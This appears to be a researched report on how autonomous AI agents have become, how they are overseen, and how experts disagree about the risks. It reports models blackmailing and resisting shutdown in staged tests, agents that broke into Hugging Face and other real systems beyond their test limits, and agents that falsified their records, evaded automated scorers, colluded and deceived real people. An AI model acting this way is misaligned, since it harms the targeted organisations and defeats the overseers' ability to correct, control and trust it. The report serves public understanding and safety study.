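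A later study of Anthropic's own staff found that by August 2026, the agents they direct were working six times as many hours as the staff. But the agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. These findings can both be true because one engineer runs many agents at once. An engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". So people still interrupt the work often, but Gwern expects firms to remove this delay.

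How much an agent does alone also depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues use a scale from 1, where the user makes the decisions, to 5, where the user only watches.

| Type of agent | Number in the Index | Usual level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents, which operate websites | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents, while a firm sets them up | 13 | 1 to 2 |
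| The same business agents, once running | 13 | Often 3 to 5 |

A single product can cover much of the scale. ChatGPT can answer a question at level 1 and fill in forms on a website at level 4, though it asks for approval before it pays. Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, keeps working once it has a request, and its user cannot easily step in until it finishes. Many business agents start without a request, for instance when an email arrives.

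Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four others, which also run autonomously. They searched for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, and 135 of the 240 items were not public. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Some of those developers may have good safeguards that they do not publish, but customers and regulators have no way to check them.

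### Who decides what the AI works on?

Suppose an online bookshop is charging some customers twice. A few years ago its programmer might have pasted parts of the code into a chatbot and asked for ideas. Now she can give the whole problem to a coding agent.

| Decision | With a chatbot | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to fix the double charge | Manager | Manager |
| Which parts of the program to read | Programmer | Agent |
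| What is causing the fault | Programmer, with suggestions | Agent |
| How to rewrite the code | Programmer, with suggestions | Agent |
| Which tests to run and when to try again | Programmer | Agent |
| Whether to allow a risky command | Programmer | Programmer, if the agent has to ask |
| Whether to release the repair | Programmer | Programmer |

The manager still sets the goal and the programmer still makes the final decision, so this looks like the division of labour that Drexler predicts. But a technical choice can also be a business decision. Suppose the agent stops the double charges by refusing any second payment from the same card within five minutes. The tests pass, but the shop also turns away customers who quickly come back for another book, and nobody has asked the manager whether he would accept those lost sales.

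The programmer could catch this in review if she has time to read the code closely. NDTV reports that engineers at Anthropic each submit about five times as many changes as they did six months earlier. The company has said that Claude writes 80 per cent of its code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

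Anthropic has tried to measure how far this has gone in its own research, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The bookshop's agent would be at level 4. At level 5, it would notice the double charges itself, decide to fix them and release the repair without telling anyone.

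Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work Anthropic measured was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. Anthropic took these figures from internal records such as staff messages and used its own models to do the rating. A company that sells AI has reason to make its product look capable and to say that people remain in charge.

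OpenAI, too, says that people are still in charge. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities". This is again a company's account of itself, and it leaves open how much AI-written summaries and suggestions influence those people.

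The best outside check comes from METR, which examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found staff used the company's models mainly as assistants and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous work, though this might soon change. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But Anthropic could censor confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Globaia reports that METR itself thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

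The automation of AI research could be measured better. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much of a company's research budget is spent on capital, such as computers, and whether people's ability to oversee research keeps up with its pace. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that, for now, the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

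On all the evidence so far, people still set AI agents' goals, but automated systems do most of the supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and the company says an automatic monitor checked every action before it happened. The monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people look at roughly 50 of them, according to Mint. Some arrangement like this is unavoidable because no staff could read a billion decisions, but it means human control over the agents depends largely on how well other AI systems choose what people see.

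### Promises to keep AI subordinate

Some companies say they will stop short of autonomous superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed very advanced AI that always serves people, focuses on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and stays within limits. He contrasted this with an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

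Microsoft's stated aim is the closest of any large company's to the prediction that designers will confine AI to specific tasks, but it does not require a person to approve each action. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which firms use to build their own agents, is among the products that Staufer and colleagues found running without human involvement once a firm had set them up. Those agents mostly do bounded office work, which is consistent with Microsoft's aim, though the aim leaves the company wide discretion.

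The physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He wants companies to build tools that lack at least one of the three, and he proposes legal limits on computing power to enforce this. AlphaFold and self-driving cars would meet his standard because they are narrow, even though the cars act on their own. The newest agents are general and increasingly autonomous, so by his standard developers are moving in the wrong direction. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), one of the papers that Kolt cites against building such systems, argues that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control.

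Very little obliges the companies to do any of this. Managers can change the aims stated in a company's blog post when a competitor gets ahead. Anthropic has gone further than most. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that it has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. That would make it easier to discover if Anthropic had handed over more control to AI than it admitted. But Anthropic offered this voluntarily, and METR's experience in the autumn shows that a company can still decide what the public sees.

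Competition makes such promises hard to keep. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects a future in which AI does most of the work while people keep control of its direction, and believes it is already on that path. It has also called for a way for rival laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together and verify that the others have done so. It argues that if only one laboratory paused, the main effect would be to change which one leads. In September 2026 Amodei asked for government regulation, but President Trump rejected new rules.

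## Have AI systems acted outside the limits set for them?

People limit AI agents with instructions, permissions and sealed test environments, and a system that was only a tool would stay inside those limits. In 2025 Anthropic said it knew of no real case of a deployed model deliberately turning against the organisation using it (statement reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Its evidence of such behaviour came from situations its researchers had invented. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each found that agents they were testing had broken into real organisations' systems or tried to deceive real people.

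### Blackmail and shutdown in staged tests

In Anthropic's best-known test, Claude 4 worked at a fictional company, where it could infer from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown (Thorstad, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026).

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In a deliberately extreme version of the test, some models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

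These rates do not show how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone. According to the study, as quoted by Willison, the models did such things when that was "the only way" to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, and NDTV notes that they had only two options. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came from deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. But the scenario, with its affair, deadline and single way out, also resembles a familiar plot, and a model trained on a vast amount of fiction may be continuing the story. The test can't show which explanation is right, but a company that gave such a model access to its email could be harmed in either case.

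The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to blackmail much less in tests of this kind, though they also seem better at recognising a test. Alongside further staged tests on newer models, Anthropic (2026) points to an unstaged case that was milder than the blackmail in the tests but targeted a real person. An autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library, and the library's maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

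Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested more directly whether models would resist being shut down. It gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a program that shut them down. It counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

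The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. When the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

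In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models examined what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it reasoned through the same test. The team concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. The model stopped resisting once the instructions said that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that resistance also stopped when the team told models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, a warning that should have made a system that wanted to survive resist harder.

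Thorstad also notes that this is one study of one task, that nobody would have been harmed if a model had kept running, and that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to treat the test as evidence of a coming catastrophe. But the follow-up fits Omohundro's point that a machine may resist being switched off simply to finish its task. In these tests, a sufficiently clear instruction outweighed that goal, but operators would have to think of giving it beforehand, and a plain order to comply was not enough for Grok 4.

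### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and the notes they wrote as they worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

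OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. For the test, OpenAI had switched off Sol's filters against hacking.

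Much of the trouble started with faulty tasks, since about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for taking a forbidden route. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the codes they already had.

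The usual account, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the notes of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the results pointed to the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. Almost all showed an interest in the scorer, and most also hoped to find solutions. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

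The agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few were more cautious. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but first asked the group for consent. A third vetoed the email as manipulation, even though these agents were working from a computer they had hijacked. The agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so.

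People who blame the test can point to the impossible tasks, the missing filters and the shared system through which the agents found one another. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune. The agents may also have mistaken one another's messages for instructions.

Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, takes a more pessimistic view and calls the attack "a major warning shot". OpenAI had good reason to prefer a purely technical explanation, but it concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop.

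The faulty tasks explain why the agents looked for a way round, but not why agents went ahead after writing that they should not. The agents were pursuing a passing score, and treated the instruction to use only the specified flaw as an obstacle. They were not following their instructions too literally, because an agent that did so would have given up.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses any important removals. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and they could not rule out that it misled them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI did not ask them to investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

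### Real targets in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those tests, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the tests.

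Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What happened | When the signs appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data | It recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers | It considered the possibility and decided that everything was simulated |
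| An internal test model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the company was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the scene. It needed an account to publish the package, and an email address to open the account. Along the way, it tried and failed to raise money for a phone number. Anthropic accepts that a person would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

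Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Bad configuration is a stronger explanation here than at Hugging Face, because the models were told explicitly, and falsely, that nothing outside was real. The explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7. In two of its four runs, that model reasoned that a company it knew to be real must be part of the exercise, a convenient conclusion because the alternative was to stop. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and when it disclosed the incidents it was still discussing an outside review with METR.

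AISI's case is harder to attribute to a mistaken belief. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. About one Mythos 5 run in five therefore included such an action, compared with about one in 23,500 of the tests that Anthropic searched. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the filters, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them, so AISI's runs were not independent.

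In the most serious run, which Fourie describes, Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code approved. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking a new identity. It also sent harmful files to real people. AISI says nobody told the agent to deceive anyone and that the deception was a by-product of trying to finish the task.

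Some faulty instructions from AISI led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But it also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not determine to what extent the agent understood that the people were real.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner never wanted. The comparison fits the view that these systems are doing their jobs too single-mindedly, but it is not very reassuring, because a system that behaves this way can harm the people using it whether or not it has goals of its own.

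All these cases came from security tests, in which developers ask a model to act as an attacker and remove some of its safeguards. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity by these models outside testing. According to The Decoder, however, METR has collected 44 incidents from leading companies in which an agent went against what its user wanted, escaped from a test environment or falsified its results. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks agents completed in the same period.

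### Aims beyond the task

The agents that attacked Hugging Face began with an assignment but adopted further aims that no person had given them, so they were not behaving as tools. They collected passwords and gained control of other computers because these might be useful, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. They also looked for ways to falsify the record of their work, and about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications. When the agents gave a reason for falsifying a record, it was to fool the automated scorer.

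The agents' help for one another is the hardest part of their behaviour to explain as simply pursuing a task. Some risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. One agent with most of its computing budget left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, then reasoned that it had probably disqualified itself already and wrote "Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher suggested that this might come from training, which had taught agents to cooperate in certain cases. If so, it would be an example of goal misgeneralisation, like the agent that kept collecting keys.

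The same conduct is also evidence against a general drive to survive, since some agents volunteered to end their own runs. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen passwords, one of the remaining agents guessed that the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to get past automated security checks but only rare and weak signs of agents planning to hide from people. Nothing in the three cases suggests that an agent sought lasting control over anybody.

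People did find out about every case, but not equally soon:

| Case | Earliest known activity | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents used unauthorised message boards from May; the break-in began on 11 July | Hugging Face caught the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July |
| Anthropic | April | Anthropic searched old records on 23 and 24 July |
| AISI | 25 July | A security alarm went off on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour |

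AISI's response is the best example of people stopping a system while it was still active. At Hugging Face, a large share of the agents had already stopped, all at about the same moment early on 12 July, before the company locked out the rest. Wijk and colleagues do not know why those agents stopped. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were until OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

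OpenAI also had an earlier chance to intervene. On 4 July, agents caused an outage by overloading an internal system they were using to communicate. OpenAI investigated, erased the messages and approved new tests on 7 July. Agents were communicating again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July.

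People could still revoke passwords, reject code and end runs, so none of this amounted to a takeover. But AISI says the margin was narrow in several instances and depended on an alert person, not on a barrier that would reliably hold back a more capable agent. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security alone will solve this. The agents at Hugging Face also left tens of thousands of messages where investigators could read them, so catching them is weak evidence that people would catch a system that was trying to hide.

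## How is expert opinion divided?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts whether future systems will be tools with no goals of their own, and whether people can always turn off one that behaves badly. The answers formed two patterns, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

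Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students and members of a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. They rated nine statements, seven of which appear below, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

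| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
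| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only 37 per cent of respondents agreed that AIs will be tools, and the rest either disagreed or chose a neutral score. The average score for that statement was 3.06, almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

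The three professions gave similar answers on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. They differed much more on the off switch, where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Academics also doubted that existing methods can produce AGI, so some may worry less about control because they don't expect such a powerful system soon.

Field found the two patterns by checking which answers went together. Experts who expected AIs to be tools also tended to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can turn the machines off, and they wanted AGI sooner. The patterns group opinions rather than experts, and many experts evidently mix the two. Since 43 per cent called catastrophic risks overstated and 77 per cent said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions.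 These views are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still be serious.

The averages for safety researchers need the most caution because they almost certainly come from only seven people. Each average matches a whole number divided by seven (13/7 rounds to 1.86, for example). If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 on the off-switch statement, the average would have risen from 1.29 to 1.86. Most of the safety researchers also came from the Cambridge fellowship, which funded the survey.

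The low response rate affects every figure. If only half of the people Field invited thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but those people were a little over three times as likely to reply as the others, the survey would still have shown 77 per cent agreement. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the tool view?

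Field suggests that some experts are sceptical about AI risk more because they do not know the research than because they reject its premises. Experts in the survey reported how well they knew several terms, including Bostrom's "instrumental convergence".

The paper's abstract understates how many experts had heard of the term. It says that only 21 per cent had, but according to the text, that is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. In the table of results, 63 per cent had either never heard of the term or only heard of it. The other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, so at least that many had heard of it.

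Opinions varied with knowledge. Among people familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 per cent expected future AIs to be tools, compared with 41 per cent of the others. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising systems more capable than people. Only 15 per cent of those who knew that term well or fairly well thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

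Even that small link may not mean that learning about the research changes people's minds, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. The sample also included fellows who had chosen to work on AI safety, and who would naturally know its vocabulary and take its concerns seriously. A sceptic could even argue that knowing less about machine learning makes people more concerned, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about its practical side.

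Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One text was Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, and another was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. The result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds once they heard the arguments, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of what a year's study might do. Some prominent sceptics, including LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor, have debated those arguments in public for years. In Field's data, unfamiliarity is associated with the tool view, but the data do not show that it causes that view.

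### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed far more people. It questioned researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, but released the latest results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, the group sent 19,874 invitations, got replies from about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them. It asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About half the researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and about a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier.

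We can't tell from these answers how many researchers expect AI to act as an agent. Somebody who thinks AI will always obey might still put the risk at 10 per cent, because a terrorist could order it to design a virus. A researcher who gives a high estimate isn't necessarily pessimistic overall. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

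Small changes in wording can produce very different forecasts. In the latest survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, which is 56 years later. By comparison, eight years of progress in AI, from 2016 to 2024, brought the first date forward by 19 years.

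Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The surveys show that worry about catastrophe extends well beyond a few campaigners, but an estimate of 10 per cent from someone with no particular mechanism in mind reflects unease more than calculation.

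The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month so that it can compare their predictions with what happens and find out whose forecasts deserve trust. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the panel, which was introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The institute's 2026 paper, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, also covers superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. According to the paper, recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

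Some of these predictions will be easy to check, such as the median expert's forecast that the world's largest data centres will have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about 2.6 times the 2024 level. Forecasters cannot build a similar track record on human extinction, and those who are good at estimating electricity demand may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a superintelligence would obey. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier tournament run by the institute put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at about 3 per cent. That is lower than the AI Impacts median, but the tournament's figure does not include a permanent loss of power.

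The institute has also had to correct how it described a result. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. It first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after readers objected, according to comments on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different because a panellist who thinks the rapid scenario very unlikely might still answer 23 per cent, expecting about a quarter of any panel to call progress rapid whatever happened.

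### Where the arguments part

Koçak and colleagues studied experts' reasoning instead of their estimates, in work released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI since 2018, and sorted each step of an argument into one of five kinds. For example, Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently includes a forecast (AI systems will eventually modify themselves) and a claim about cause and effect (such a system could store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody could guarantee how it would behave). It also relies on the unstated fact that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

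Koçak and colleagues compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the steps where each disagreement began.

| Kind of step | Share of the steps in the arguments | Share of the steps where disagreement began |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

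Experts on both sides mostly accept the same facts and want the same things. They disagree mainly about what AI will do and why, and to a small extent about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether well-behaved AI systems could make another system's failure recoverable.

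Koçak and colleagues describe the dispute as one of design versus emergence. Optimists see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, while pessimists see it as a process that may go beyond what its makers can foresee. This is close to Field's division between tool and agent, although the two studies used very different methods. Framing the dispute this way also suggests that better evidence could narrow it, at least among people who have not yet taken a side. The experts themselves may be harder to move. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which opposing experts worked through their differences for months and still hardly converged.

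The podcast shows how prominent people argue, but not how many experts agree with them. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic, but this ratio depends on whom the host invited. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments that language models had extracted and had no reservations about 196, so the models seem to have summarised the speakers accurately.

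### Many experts worry more about people

Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey were most worried about false information when asked about the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent considered its spread through AI a substantial or extreme concern. About 70 per cent said the same of authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, and 46 per cent said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer.

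Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked experts to write about AI's effects by 2040. A large share said their first concern was people using AI to exploit, manipulate or oppress others, rather than AI going rogue. Tim Bray, a former vice-president at Amazon, blamed "the people who are financing and deploying it". Devin Fidler, a foresight strategist, compared the fear of runaway AI to worrying about an asteroid while a wildfire approaches the house. He doubted that a rogue AI could do anything that a rogue person would not try first.

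The canvassing collected opinions from invited writers, many of them entrepreneurs and consultants, so its proportions are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. It is also old. One contributor calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024, when few AI agents could work for long without help.

But a newer study also puts misuse near the top. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. According to IDM, 26.8 per cent put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, and 23.5 per cent chose the centralisation of power. The specialists rated 18 of 24 risks as more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane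 can cost that much.

People who rank misuse first may still doubt that AI will remain under control. Researchers can give the worst outcomes a 10 per cent chance and still spend more time worrying about fake videos, which they already see.

### Who answers, and when

All of these surveys took place before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An October poll by the website Cybernews gives a rough idea of opinion since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent of the researchers found it very plausible, and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Most still saw human use of AI as the greater danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll,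 reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only 34 per cent favoured a slower pace, and just as many wanted a faster one.

That may be a real change, but Cybernews questioned only 103 people, asked a different question, and ran its survey after weeks of alarming headlines. About 22 per cent of its respondents said that AGI had already arrived, while 52 per cent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

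Expert opinion can vary as much with who is asked as with when they are asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group made up largely of junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate, which gives some credibility to their views on the pace of progress but doesn't confirm their fears about where it will lead.

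The largest surveys probably underrepresent the people who know the newest systems best, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers and the leading companies now publish less. Some of those companies' staff have spoken publicly. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, L.A. Times, 2026). Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

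Palisade Research then published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams were overrepresented. Employees may also have reasons to exaggerate the power of what they are building. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the interviewees, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

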